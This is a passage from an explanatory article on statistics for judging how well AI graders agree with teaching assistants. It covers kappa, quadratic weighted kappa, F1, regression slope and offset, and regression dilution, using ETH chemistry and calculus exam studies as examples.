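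Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept using the scores as often as before, but without regard to the answers:

kappa = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers on which the graders agree exactly. P<sub>e</sub> is the product of the two graders' shares for each score, summed over all scores. For the AI that always gives a two, P<sub>e</sub> is 0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.70. This equals P<sub>o</sub>, so kappa is 0.

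Plain kappa still treats all disagreements alike. QWK gives each one a penalty equal to the squared distance between the scores:

QWK = 1 − Σ w<sub>ij</sub>O<sub>ij</sub> / Σ w<sub>ij</sub>E<sub>ij</sub>, with w<sub>ij</sub> = (i − j)²

O<sub>ij</sub> is the share of answers that the TA scored i and the AI scored j. E<sub>ij</sub> is the share expected by chance, which is the share of answers the TA scored i multiplied by the share the AI scored j. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) illustrates the weighting with essays scored from 1 to 6. If a human gave a 6, an AI score of 5 is a minor disagreement and a score of 1 is a severe one. The formula gives these penalties of 1 and 25.

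The AI that always gives a two is off by one point on 20 answers and by two points on 10. The total penalty is 20 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 60, or 0.6 per answer. Shuffling its grades would change nothing, since they are all the same, so the expected penalty is also 0.6 and QWK is 0.

A little algebra makes QWK easier to interpret. When the scores are evenly spaced, the formula is equivalent to

QWK = 2 × covariance / [TA variance + AI variance + (difference between the means)²]

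The covariance is large when the AI gives high scores to the same answers as the TA. The denominator grows when the AI is more lenient or harsher than the TA on average. If both graders have the same mean and the same variance, QWK is the correlation between their scores. Statisticians call the expression on the right Lin's concordance correlation coefficient. Cvengros and Kortemeyer used it to compare the totals from repeated runs of their AI and found a median of 0.977.

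### What QWK rewards

The following invented AIs all grade the same 100 answers:

| What the AI does | Exact agreement | Macro F1 | Kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every answer a two | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gives twos, but recognises 5 of the 20 ones | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gives twos, but recognises 5 of the 10 zeros | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Makes 30 errors, all of one point | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
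| Makes 30 errors, all of two points | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.42 | −0.07 |
| Gives one point less than the TA, but never below zero | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.38 |

(In the fourth row, the AI gives 20 of the twos a one, 3 of the ones a two, 3 of the ones a zero and 4 of the zeros a one. In the fifth, it gives 20 of the twos a zero and all 10 zeros a two.)

The two AIs with 30 errors have similar exact agreement, macro F1 and kappa. Only QWK separates them clearly. The difference would matter to students, because one AI is never off by more than a point, while the other gives 20 students zero for a perfect answer.

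QWK also depends heavily on the extremes of the scale. Recognising five scores of 0 raises it from 0 to 0.44, while recognising five scores of 1 raises it only to 0.10, even though exact agreement is 0.75 in both cases. On a question that most students answer perfectly, the grading of a few very poor answers can determine whether QWK looks acceptable.

The AI in the last row matches the TA's score on only ten answers, while the AI that gives everyone a two matches 70, yet the AI in the last row has the higher QWK. It grades harshly but can tell good answers from bad ones. Its scores are further from the TA's, with a mean squared error of 0.9 compared with 0.6. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization* recommends QWK for assessments in which the order of scores matters more than numerical error. That makes sense for ranking essays or for a course that sets its pass mark after seeing the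 results. If the pass mark is fixed, an AI that takes one point off every answer could fail much of the class.

### Where kappa and QWK mislead

Kappa depends on the base rate. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, examine two paradoxes that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. Both concern yes/no decisions and are easy to apply to grading.

In the first paradox, high agreement comes with low kappa. Two graders might agree on 85 of 100 answers. If they both credit 40 and both reject 45, kappa is 0.70. If they both credit 80 and both reject 5, kappa is only 0.32, because they would often agree by chance on such an easy question.

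The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when two graders differ more in leniency. If they agree on 60 of 100 answers and one of them credits 60 answers in all, kappa is 0.13 when the other credits 70 and 0.26 when the other credits only 30. The larger gap in leniency lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the same observed agreement gives a higher kappa.

The low kappa in the first paradox is partly justified. Of the 20 answers that at least one grader rejected on the easy question, both rejected only 5, so there is little evidence that they recognise wrong answers in the same way. But a reader who sees only the kappa of 0.32 cannot tell whether the graders are poor or the question was easy. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement on positive and negative decisions separately, which avoids this confusion.

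With more than two scores, QWK also depends on where on the scale the agreement lies. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023) took an essay-scoring model that agreed exactly with the human score on 66% of essays, on a scale from 0 to 3, with a QWK of 0.77. They then altered the table of results so that more of the agreements fell on a score of 1. Exact agreement stayed at 66%, but QWK fell to 0.60. When they moved the largest block of agreements from the middle of the scale to one end, QWK rose to 0.86. Agreement at the ends increases the spread of the scores, and QWK measures errors relative to that spread.

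The paper also gives an example in which two raters score 1,000 essays, give nearly all of them a 9, and disagree on four. QWK is 0.49, although the raters agree on 99.6% of the essays (the paper prints 99.8%).

Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, proved that agreement on the middle score can have no effect on QWK. This happens when the number of scores is odd and one grader uses the scale symmetrically, for example giving as many zeros as twos on a 0–2 scale. In his example there are three scores and 29 cases, and the graders never agree on the middle score. Exact agreement is 0.45 and QWK is 0.50. Adding 71 cases to which both give the middle score raises exact agreement to 0.84 but leaves QWK at 0.50. In the covariance formula, when one grader's mean is the middle score, these added cases change only the number of cases by which the covariance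 and the spread are divided, and that number cancels.

The number of score levels matters too. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, showed that QWK tends to rise as the scale gets finer. Doewes and colleagues tested this on essays that two people had scored. They trained the same kind of model to predict the higher of the two scores, their mean or their sum. The results for one essay question were:

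| Measure | Higher score | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The human scores were the same throughout. Doubling every score leaves quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) unchanged, so the sum probably has a higher QWK than the mean because rounding the mean to a whole score loses information. Unweighted kappa is lower for the sum because exact matches are harder on a finer scale. Changing the marking scheme from whole points to quarter points could therefore make the same AI look better or worse, depending on the measure.

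Linearly weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement by the distance between the two grades instead of the square of that distance. It was the most stable of the three in this test, and Warrens recommends it for anyone who wants a single number. It also suits grading in one respect, because wrongly losing two points hurts a student twice as much as losing one, not four times as much. But linear weights usually give lower values than quadratic weights. *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter* cites a comparison of 20 published tables in which quadratic weights gave the higher value in 19, and warns that researchers may choose them for that reason.

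Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, found QWK unstable or misleading when they varied the size of the dataset, the class imbalance and the range of scores. They favour variants of Gwet's AC2, which, unlike QWK, treats little of the agreement as due to chance when one score dominates. This avoids the first paradox, but with quadratic weights the AI that gives everyone a two gets an AC2 of 0.80. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) supplements QWK with the share of scores that differ by at most one point, partly because both its human and its AI scores clustered around their averages. The same AI gets 0.90 on that measure. These measures are more stable because they are less sensitive to whether the AI can tell answers apart, which is what an examiner most needs to know on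 an easy question. Publishing the full table of AI scores against TA scores is safer, since readers can calculate any of these measures from it.

Finally, errors in the human scores limit how high QWK can go. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the highest QWK that a perfect scorer could reach and shows that the QWK between two human graders can underestimate it. The covariance formula shows this in a simple case. If 80% of the variance in each human's scores reflects real differences between the essays and 20% is random error, two such humans would have a QWK of 0.80 with each other. An AI that always gave the true score would have a QWK of 1.6/1.8 = 0.89 with either of them. The human errors would keep its QWK below 1, but it would exceed 0.80 because the AI makes no errors of its own.

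### The 2025 chemistry exam

Cvengros and Kortemeyer's study of the ETH chemistry exam shows how these measures work on real grades. The exam was the final for a general chemistry course for students of biology, pharmacy and health sciences. It had six problems in 46 parts and was worth 60 points. Of the 459 students, 296 agreed to take part in the study, which gives 13,616 graded parts.

The AI was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025 that can read images. For each exam page, it received a scan of the student's work and an image of the matching rubric page. It returned points and a short justification for each part. Grading all the exams took about three hours and cost around $100. Only the TAs' grades counted toward the students' marks.

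The researchers treated each point value as a class and sorted the question types by how well the AI did. ("Combination" parts mix types, such as drawing a molecule and then naming it. Each part has 296 graded answers, one per student.)

| Question type | Parts | Classes | Exact agreement | Macro F1 | Normed F1 | Macro precision | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
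| Short answer | 6 | 9 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Chemical reaction | 3 | 6 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Numerical | 18 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Symbolic | 3 | 6 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Combination | 4 | 13 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Drawing | 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
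| Graphing | 1 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| **All** | 46 | 27 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The AI did best on written explanations and chemical equations and worst on graphs. The researchers suspect that the background grid made the graphs harder to read. But long answers, drawing and graphing had only one part each, so those rows reflect the individual question as much as the question type.

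Overall exact agreement is 0.64, but the pooled macro F1 is only 0.30, well below the 0.42 average for the separate question types, weighted by number of answers. Pooling creates 27 classes, and macro F1 gives a very rare score as much weight as zero or full marks. The same score can also mean different things, since half a point is full marks on one part and partial credit on another. A few classes may consist of scores that no TA could have given, because the AI exceeded the maximum on three answers and gave negative totals on some true/false questions. Any such class has an F1 of zero.

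Near misses explain some of the disagreement, but not most of it. Over all 13,616 answers, the AI's average error was 0.21 points, less than one quarter-point step. But 64% of the answers had no error, so the average error on the rest must have been about 0.58 points, more than two steps. The average part was worth only 1.3 points.

The paper's printed formula for accuracy doesn't match its results. It adds true positives and true negatives for each class, divides by the number of answers, and averages over the classes. Each mismatched answer is an error for two classes and a true negative for all the others, so for exact agreement A and n classes the formula gives

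1 − 2 × (1 − A) / n

With A = 0.64 and 27 classes, the formula gives 0.97. On the graphing question it would give 0.73, although the AI matched the TA's score only a third of the time. The reported 0.64 fits the paper's verbal definition, the share of scores that agree exactly, so the mistake is in the formula, not the results. Anyone who reuses the formula will greatly overstate exact agreement, especially on a scale with many levels.

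The researchers define F1 in the text as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but their printed formula averages the F1 scores of the separate classes. On the graphing question, F1 is 0.12, below both the precision of 0.23 and the recall of 0.21. A harmonic mean always lies between its two numbers, so they must have used the printed formula.

### What counts as guessing?

Because macro F1 tends to fall as the number of classes n rises, Cvengros and Kortemeyer introduce a "normed F1":

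normed F1 = (F1 − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

They describe it as 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for random guessing and negative for anything worse. But there are many ways to guess. Suppose a grader ignores the answers and gives each score with some fixed frequency. If the TAs give a score with frequency p and the guesser gives it with frequency q, the expected F1 for that score is about 2pq / (p + q). For the 100 answers in the worked example, three kinds of guessing give these results:

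| Way of guessing | Macro F1 | Normed F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses each score as often as the TAs do | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Uses all three scores equally often | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Always gives a two | 0.27 | −0.09 |

If a grader guesses without using any information about the answers, its expected F1 for one score is the harmonic mean of p, the share of answers the TAs gave that score, and q, the share the grader gave it. The harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary average, and the ordinary averages add up to 1 over all n scores, so the grader's expected macro F1 cannot exceed 1/n. It reaches 1/n, which is zero on the rescaled measure, only when the grader guesses each score as often as the TAs give it.

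A positive normed F1 is thus good evidence that the AI can distinguish between answers to some extent. A negative one is harder to interpret. The invented AI that gave one point less than the TA has a normed F1 of −0.25, lower than any guesser's in the table, although it separates good answers from bad ones fairly well. Cvengros and Kortemeyer call the AI's performance on graphing "worse-than-random", but the negative value could also mean that the AI distributed its scores very differently from the TAs.

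Macro-averaged recall is a better test here. If a grader guesses blindly, its expected recall for each score is the share of answers to which it gives that score. These shares add up to 1, so with n possible scores its expected average recall is 1/n however it guesses, provided the TAs used every score. On the graphing question, the AI's macro-averaged recall was 0.21, compared with 0.20 for guessing, so by this measure its exact scores were about as good as blind guesses.

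The researchers put chance accuracy for exact agreement at only 10% with ten classes. This holds for a guesser who picks each class equally often, but not for one who always gives the most common score.

### Why the totals agree better than the problems

Cvengros and Kortemeyer also compared the AI's and TAs' points for whole problems and for the whole exam. They report R², the share of the variance in the AI's scores that a linear fit to the TAs' scores explains. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.85 on the six problems and was 0.91 on the exam total.

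They explain that random errors partly cancel in the sum, but real differences between students do not, because students who do well on one problem tend to do well on the others.

An invented exam shows the size of the effect. It has six equally weighted problems, and on each one R² is 0.75, so the variance from real differences is three times the variance from AI errors. The errors are independent of one another. When the six scores are added, the error variance grows by a factor of 6. If students' TA scores on different problems have a correlation of 0.5, the variance from real differences grows by a factor of 6 × (1 + 5 × 0.5) = 21. The ratio rises from 3 to 10.5, and R² rises to 10.5/11.5:

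| Correlation between TA scores on different problems | R² on each problem | R² on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

R² improves only if the errors cancel and students who do well on one problem also tend to do well on the others. Without that correlation, the differences between students would average out as fast as the errors. The bottom row comes from the Spearman–Brown formula, which the researchers cite from classical test theory. The formula assumes that all the problems measure the same ability.

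The researchers' repeated AI runs provide some direct evidence of cancellation. When the AI graded the same part again, its score typically varied by 0.25 points. If the variations on the 46 parts were independent, the total would vary by about √46 × 0.25 = 1.7 points, and if they all went in the same direction, it would vary by 11.5. The total actually varied by 1.92 points, so most of the variation between runs canceled. This doesn't show whether mistakes that the AI repeats in every run also cancel.

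Some repeated mistakes affect particular students. If the AI has trouble reading someone's handwriting, that student may lose points on every problem. In the invented exam, with a correlation of 0.5 between the TA scores, R² on the total would fall from 0.91 to 0.84 if the errors on different problems had a correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.

Other mistakes affect every student. In the chemistry exam, the AI's grades averaged 0.08 points per part lower than the TAs'. That is a third of the smallest step on the marking scale, but over 46 parts it adds up to about 3.7 points. Such a shift can't be detected from R², which does not change when every student loses the same number of points.

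## Slope, offset and R²: finding over-crediting and under-crediting in total scores

Researchers check whether an AI gives too many or too few points by fitting a regression line to the AI's and the TAs' total scores and reporting its slope, offset and R². The slope and offset together show how far the AI's scores are above or below the TAs' on average for weak, middling and strong students. But mistakes in the TAs' grades also affect the line, and can make an unbiased AI look lenient to weak students and harsh to strong ones.

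### The regression line

Let T be a student's total score from the TAs and A the total from the AI. On a plot with T on the horizontal axis and A on the vertical axis, each student is a point, and perfect agreement would put every point on the identity line, A = T. Linear regression finds the line

A = a + bT

with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. Its coefficients are

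b = r × s<sub>A</sub> / s<sub>T</sub>

a = mean(A) − b × mean(T)

R² = r²

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, and s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>T</sub> are their standard deviations. The slope b is the rise in the fitted AI score for each additional TA point. The offset a is the fitted AI score for a student to whom the TAs gave nothing.

Subtracting T from both sides gives the fitted difference between the AI and the TAs:

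fitted AI score − TA score = a + (b − 1)T

A positive difference means over-credit, and a negative one means under-credit. Unless b is 1, the difference changes sign at T = a / (1 − b).

With a slope of 1, the AI's scores differ from the TAs' by the same number of points for every student, apart from scatter. The 2026 scores on the ETH thermodynamics exam come close to this, with a slope of 0.997 and an offset of 1.9 points. A slope between 0 and 1 compresses the scale. If the offset is positive, the AI gives too many points to students below the score where the fitted line crosses the line of equal scores, and too few to students above it. A slope above 1 stretches the scale, and with a negative offset the pattern is reversed.

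Kortemeyer warns against treating the offset as the AI's average surplus, because the surplus also depends on T. For example, if the slope is 0.8 and the offset is 6, a class that averages 30 points under TA grading also averages 30 under AI grading. An examiner who cares mainly about who passes should calculate the fitted difference at the pass mark.

### The 2025 calculus exam

The calculus exam that Kortemeyer and colleagues studied came from a year-long mathematics course for students of biology, chemistry and health sciences at ETH. Multiple-choice questions carried most of the points, and GPT-5 graded only the four open-ended problems, which many students had partly or completely skipped. For each problem, or part of a problem, it received an image of the student's pages and an image of the rubric. The TAs gave only whole points, while GPT-5 could give fractions but did so in just 8%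 of cases. The analysis covers 342 exams.

The TAs' average total was 7.35 points and the AI's was 7.89. The regression had a slope of about 0.92, an offset of about 1.12 and an R² of about 0.85. The fitted scores are therefore:

| TA score | Fitted AI score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | +1.12 |
| 5 | 5.72 | +0.72 |
| 10 | 10.32 | +0.32 |
| 14 | 14.00 | 0 |
| 18 | 17.68 | −0.32 |

According to the fitted line, GPT-5 over-credited students who scored below about 14 points and slightly under-credited those who scored above that. The crossing point is approximate, since a slope that rounds to 0.92 could put it anywhere from 13 to 15. The maximum score is also slightly unclear, because nineteen rubric items, one worth double, would make 20 points, but the paper divides by 18 to express the offset as a fraction.

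Kortemeyer and colleagues noticed that the AI's average was higher, but concluded from the slope that it was "more conservative" overall while giving about one extra point across the board. Both descriptions are misleading. The extra point applies only to students with a TA score near zero, and the average surplus was 0.54 points. The fitted AI scores were higher than the TA scores up to about 14 points, and the class average was 7.35, so the AI tended to be generous over most of the range in which students scored. It was "conservative" only in the sense that each additional TA point raised the fitted AI score by less than a point.

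The AI did not compress the range of scores either, since its scores were about as spread out as the TAs'. The slope is b = r × s<sub>A</sub> / s<sub>T</sub>, so the ratio of the standard deviations is b / r = 0.92 / √0.85, which is almost exactly 1. When the spreads are equal, the slope equals the correlation, so any scatter makes it less than 1.

A few extreme cases can also tilt the line. Some students wrote on the wrong pages or attached loose sheets, which the AI could miss. GPT-5 was also generally unable to give follow-up points, the credit for correct steps that build on an earlier mistake. A student whose work was on the wrong page might get 16 points from the TAs but only 2 from the AI. If the TAs' totals had a standard deviation of 4 points (the paper gives no figure), that one student would lower the slope by about 0.02, a quarter of its distance from 1. The researchers saw some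 extreme outliers in their plot. They considered the unfiltered grades possibly good enough for low-stakes feedback but not for high-stakes exams.

### What R² leaves out

An R² of 1 means that all points lie exactly on the regression line, which need not be the identity line. Cvengros and Kortemeyer describe an R² of 1 as perfect agreement, but Kortemeyer later pointed out that an AI that always gives half the TA's score also has an R² of 1, with a slope of 0.5. Legates and McCabe, in *Evaluating "Goodness-of-Fit" Measures*, attribute this problem to R² standardising away differences in means and variances.

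Those differences reappear in the mean squared difference between the two scores. NCSS's *Lins Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, a manual page for statistics software, gives a formula for it that can be rearranged into three parts:

mean of (A − T)² = [mean(A) − mean(T)]² + (s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>T</sub>)² + 2(1 − r)s<sub>A</sub>s<sub>T</sub>

The terms measure the shift in the average, the difference in spread, and the scatter. The following invented AIs have graded an exam on which the TAs' scores average 30 points with a standard deviation of 10:

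| What the AI does | Slope | Offset | R² | Shift | Spread | Scatter | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 points to every TA score | 1.0 | 3 | 1.00 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Compresses the scores towards 30 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.00 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Stretches the scores away from 30 | 1.2 | −6 | 1.00 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Gives half the TA score | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 225 | 25 | 0 | 250 |
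| Matches the TAs' mean and spread, with a correlation of 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

R² is higher for the AI that halves every score than for the one that is right on average but scattered, even though the halving AI's mean squared difference is more than twelve times as large. An examiner can correct shift and spread by rescaling the AI's scores, but rescaling can't remove scatter, because scatter affects students with the same TA score differently.

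On the calculus exam, the shift contributes 0.54² = 0.29 to the disagreement and the spread almost nothing. The scatter contributes 0.156 times the variance of the totals, which is more than the shift unless the totals had a standard deviation below 1.4 points. That is hard to believe for an exam of this length, so subtracting half a point from every AI score would have removed only a small part of the disagreement.

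AI grades can move much closer to the official grades while the correlation barely changes. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 graded Indian Physics Olympiad exams and a university quantum-mechanics exam twice, the second time with revised instructions. Correlations with the official totals ranged from 0.91 to 0.97 in the first round and from 0.93 to 0.96 in the second. But the mean absolute difference fell from 9.4% of the maximum score to 3.8% on the quantum-mechanics exam, and from 7.1% to 4.8% on the national Olympiad theory exam. Much of this improvement came from removing the model's tendency to give too many points.

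R² also depends on how much the TA scores vary among the students. Suppose an AI grades two classes equally well, with a slope of 1 and scores that scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 4 points. R² is 0.86 in a class whose TA scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 0.61 in a class whose TA scores have a standard deviation of 5.

### Why item errors flatten the line

An AI can have a slope below 1 without treating weak students' answers any differently from strong students' answers. Take an exam with M one-point items and an AI whose recall and specificity are the same on all of them. A student with T correct items gets, on average,

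T × recall + (M − T) × (1 − specificity)

points from the AI. Collecting the terms gives a line with

slope = recall + specificity − 1

offset = M × (1 − specificity)

With 20 items and a recall and specificity of 0.9, the slope is 0.8 and the offset is 2. A student with no correct items has 20 chances to get undeserved credit and averages 2 points, while one with 20 correct items can only lose credit and averages 18. If the TAs are right, these fitted differences between AI and TA totals are real, but they come from how many answers each student got right and wrong.

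The AI gives a student with 10 correct items 10 points on average, because it wrongly withholds one point and wrongly awards another. The two kinds of error therefore balance at the crossing point a / (1 − b). The AI isn't most accurate there, and it can make many wrong decisions about items even when the fitted difference is zero.

For the calculus exam, the formulas imply a specificity of about 0.94 and a recall of about 0.98, so GPT-5 would have credited about 6% of the points that students had not earned and missed about 2% of those they had. These estimates are rough, because the items differed greatly in difficulty and the AI surely graded some better than others. Still, they fit poorly with the description of GPT-5 as conservative.

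### When the TAs make mistakes

So far the TA's score has served as the student's correct score. Now suppose that it contains random error:

T = true score + TA error

Uto uses this model for essay scores and interprets the true score as the average over all the graders who might have marked the essay. The reliability of the TA grades is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of T. Because the AI and the TAs grade the same answers, only grading error lowers this reliability, not a student's bad luck with the choice of questions.

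Let the AI be unbiased, so that its score is the true score plus an error of its own, unrelated to the TA's. The covariance between A and T is then just the variance of the true scores, since the errors are unrelated to everything else. Dividing by the variance of T gives the slope:

b = variance of true scores / variance of T = reliability

a = (1 − reliability) × mean(T)

If the TA scores have a reliability of 0.9 and a mean of 30, the fitted line for an unbiased AI has a slope of 0.9 and an offset of 3. The AI then appears to give 2 extra points to students with a TA score of 10 and to take 2 points from students with a TA score of 50. Statisticians call this flattening of the slope regression dilution.

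The slope falls below 1 even when the AI is unbiased, because the TAs' grades contain errors. Among students whom the TAs gave 50 points, more received errors in their favor than against them, and their true scores average 48. An unbiased AI gives them 48 on average, which looks harsh. Among the lowest-graded students, more errors went against them, so the same AI looks generous. The AI's own errors don't affect the slope this way and only widen the scatter around the line, which lowers R². Even an AI that never made a mistake would have an R² of just 0.90, because of the TAs' errors.

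In the table of invented AIs, the one with the TAs' mean and spread and a correlation of 0.9 has a slope of 0.9 and an offset of 3. These figures could come from an unbiased AI whose errors are as large as the TAs', or from an AI that favours weak students, compared with TAs who never err. The regression cannot distinguish the two cases because the means, standard deviations and correlation are the same in both.

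The calculus exam results are ambiguous in the same way. If the TA grades had a reliability of 0.92, and GPT-5 gave every student 0.54 points too many and otherwise made errors as large as the TAs', the regression would have a slope of 0.92, an offset of 1.13 and an R² of 0.85, all within 0.01 of the published values. A uniform surplus of about half a point explains the results as well as leniency towards weak students does. The study had no second set of TA grades that could distinguish between the two explanations.

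The expected dilution depends on how a course divides the grading among TAs. If one TA grades a problem for the whole class, a strict TA lowers everyone's score by a similar amount, which affects the offset much more than the slope. If each TA grades a different group of students, differences in strictness between TAs become random error in T and flatten the line.

### Which score goes on which axis?

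Ecologists and hydrologists have argued about which axis to use for a model's predictions and which for the observations. Piñeiro, Perelman and colleagues (2008) concluded in *How to evaluate models* that observations belong on the vertical axis and predictions on the horizontal one, because swapping them distorts the slope and intercept. Applied to grading, this means regressing the TA scores on the AI scores, the reverse of what the ETH studies do.

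Pauwels, Guyot and Walker (2019), in *Evaluating model results in scatter plots*, replied that this conclusion resulted from how Piñeiro and colleagues set up their simulation. The simulation added noise with a standard deviation of 15 to the numbers from 1 to 60 and treated the noisy numbers as the observations. The predictions had almost no noise. With the observations on the horizontal axis, regression dilution alone then produces a slope of about 0.56 and an intercept of about 13.

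Pauwels and colleagues recommend putting the observations on the horizontal axis. In their example, a poorly calibrated model of the river Zwalm in Belgium predicted peak flows that were too low and low flows that were too high. These errors were clear in the regression of predictions on observations but not in the reverse regression, whose line lay close to the identity line. They also show that when both lines are drawn on the same axes, with observations horizontal, the slope of the reverse regression line is larger by a factor of 1/R².

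Each side is right about its own example. The variable on the horizontal axis should be the one with less error, and in grading, both graders err. For the calculus exam, the published figures are enough to calculate the reverse regression:

expected TA score = 0.06 + 0.92 × AI score

This line has a slope of 1.08 instead of 0.92 when drawn on the original axes. Grouping students by TA score suggests that low scorers benefit more from AI grading: the AI's average surplus is 0.7 points for students with 5 points from the TAs and almost zero for those with 15. Grouping them by AI score suggests the opposite, because the surplus is only 0.3 points at an AI score of 5 but 1.1 at 15, where the TAs gave 13.9 on average. Both results can hold for the same 342 exams because the two groupings put different students together.

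metrica, an R package for evaluating predictions, recommends a symmetric alternative called standardised major axis regression. Its slope is s<sub>A</sub> / s<sub>T</sub>, so exchanging the axes makes no difference. For the calculus exam it gives a slope of 1.00 and a surplus of about half a point throughout. That is the correct line if the AI and TA grades are equally reliable, but symmetry alone is no reason to think that they are.

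### Allowing for errors in the TA grades

The most direct remedy is to have a second TA grade the same exams, or a random sample of them, without seeing the first TA's marks. If the two TAs are equally careful and their errors are independent, the correlation between their scores estimates the reliability. Dividing the fitted slope by the reliability corrects for the dilution. In the example with a mean of 30, the corrected slope is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the corrected offset is 30 − 1 × 30 = 0.

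Averaging the two TA scores is a useful check. It raises the reliability from 0.90 to 0.95, which also raises the slope for an unbiased AI. If the slope barely changes, the AI is probably compressing the scale.

Errors-in-variables regression builds the errors of both graders into the fit. The simplest version, Deming regression, needs the ratio δ of the AI's error variance to the TAs'. With c for the covariance between A and T, its slope is

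b = [s<sub>A</sub>² − δs<sub>T</sub>² + √((s<sub>A</sub>² − δs<sub>T</sub>²)² + 4δc²)] / (2c)

and the line again passes through the two means. For the calculus exam, different assumptions about δ lead to quite different conclusions:

| Assumption | Slope | Offset | AI's surplus at a true score of 3 | AI's surplus at a true score of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI makes errors | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
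| The AI's error variance is four times the TAs' | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Both error variances are equal | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| The TAs' error variance is four times the AI's | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Only the TAs make errors | 1.08 | −0.07 | 0.18 | 1.17 |

In every row, GPT-5 gave about half a point more than the TAs on average. Whether weak or strong students gained more depends entirely on which row's assumption is used. Ordinary regression also makes an assumption, that the TAs never err, and only the opposite assumption is less plausible among those in the table.

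Researchers can estimate the TAs' error variance from double grading and the AI's from repeated runs. Repeated runs don't reveal mistakes the AI makes every time, so they understate its error variance and make the Deming slope too steep. Both corrections also assume that the AI's errors are independent of the TAs'. If an untidy answer misleads the AI and the TA in the same way, the ordinary slope is less diluted than the reliability suggests, and the correction raises it too much.

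Double grading also makes it possible to estimate how close the AI comes to the true scores. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) does this with the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). PRMSE is 1 minus the ratio of the AI's mean squared error, measured against the true scores, to the variance of the true scores. For the unbiased AI with a correlation of 0.9 with the TAs, the mean squared difference from the TAs is 20, of which the TAs' own errors account for 10. Dividing the remaining 10 by a true-score variance of 90 gives 0.11, so the PRMSE is 0.89. The paper argues for PRMSE on the grounds that an AI should not be penalised for a human grader's errors, and that its PRMSE can be compared with that of a second human.

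None of this is necessary if the aim is only to convert AI scores into the scores the TAs would have given. The examiner should then regress TA scores on AI scores in a sample the TAs have graded, and apply the resulting line to the rest. The AI's errors flatten this line too, but that is appropriate here because the remaining AI scores contain the same kind of errors. On the calculus exam, an AI score of 15 becomes 13.9. Solving the published equation A = 1.12 + 0.92T for T would instead give 15.1, which is more than a point too high on average.

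Such a correction is valid only for similar exams and students. Because it is linear, it leaves the ranking unchanged and cannot fix errors caused by the AI misreading a particular student's work. It also pulls every score towards the class average, so a student's corrected score depends partly on how well the rest of the class did.

### Measuring agreement in points

Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, argue that correlation and regression are the wrong tools for deciding whether one method can replace another. A high correlation is almost guaranteed when two methods are meant to measure the same thing in a varied group of people. They propose calculating the difference between the methods for each person, then the mean d and standard deviation s of those differences. If the differences are roughly normally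 distributed, about 95% of them lie between d − 1.96s and d + 1.96s, the limits of agreement. Someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, ideally before seeing the data.

Their example compares two devices for measuring how fast a person can breathe out. The readings of 17 people had a correlation of 0.94 and differed by only 2 litres per minute on average. But the limits of agreement ran from about −80 to +76 litres per minute, far too wide for clinical use.

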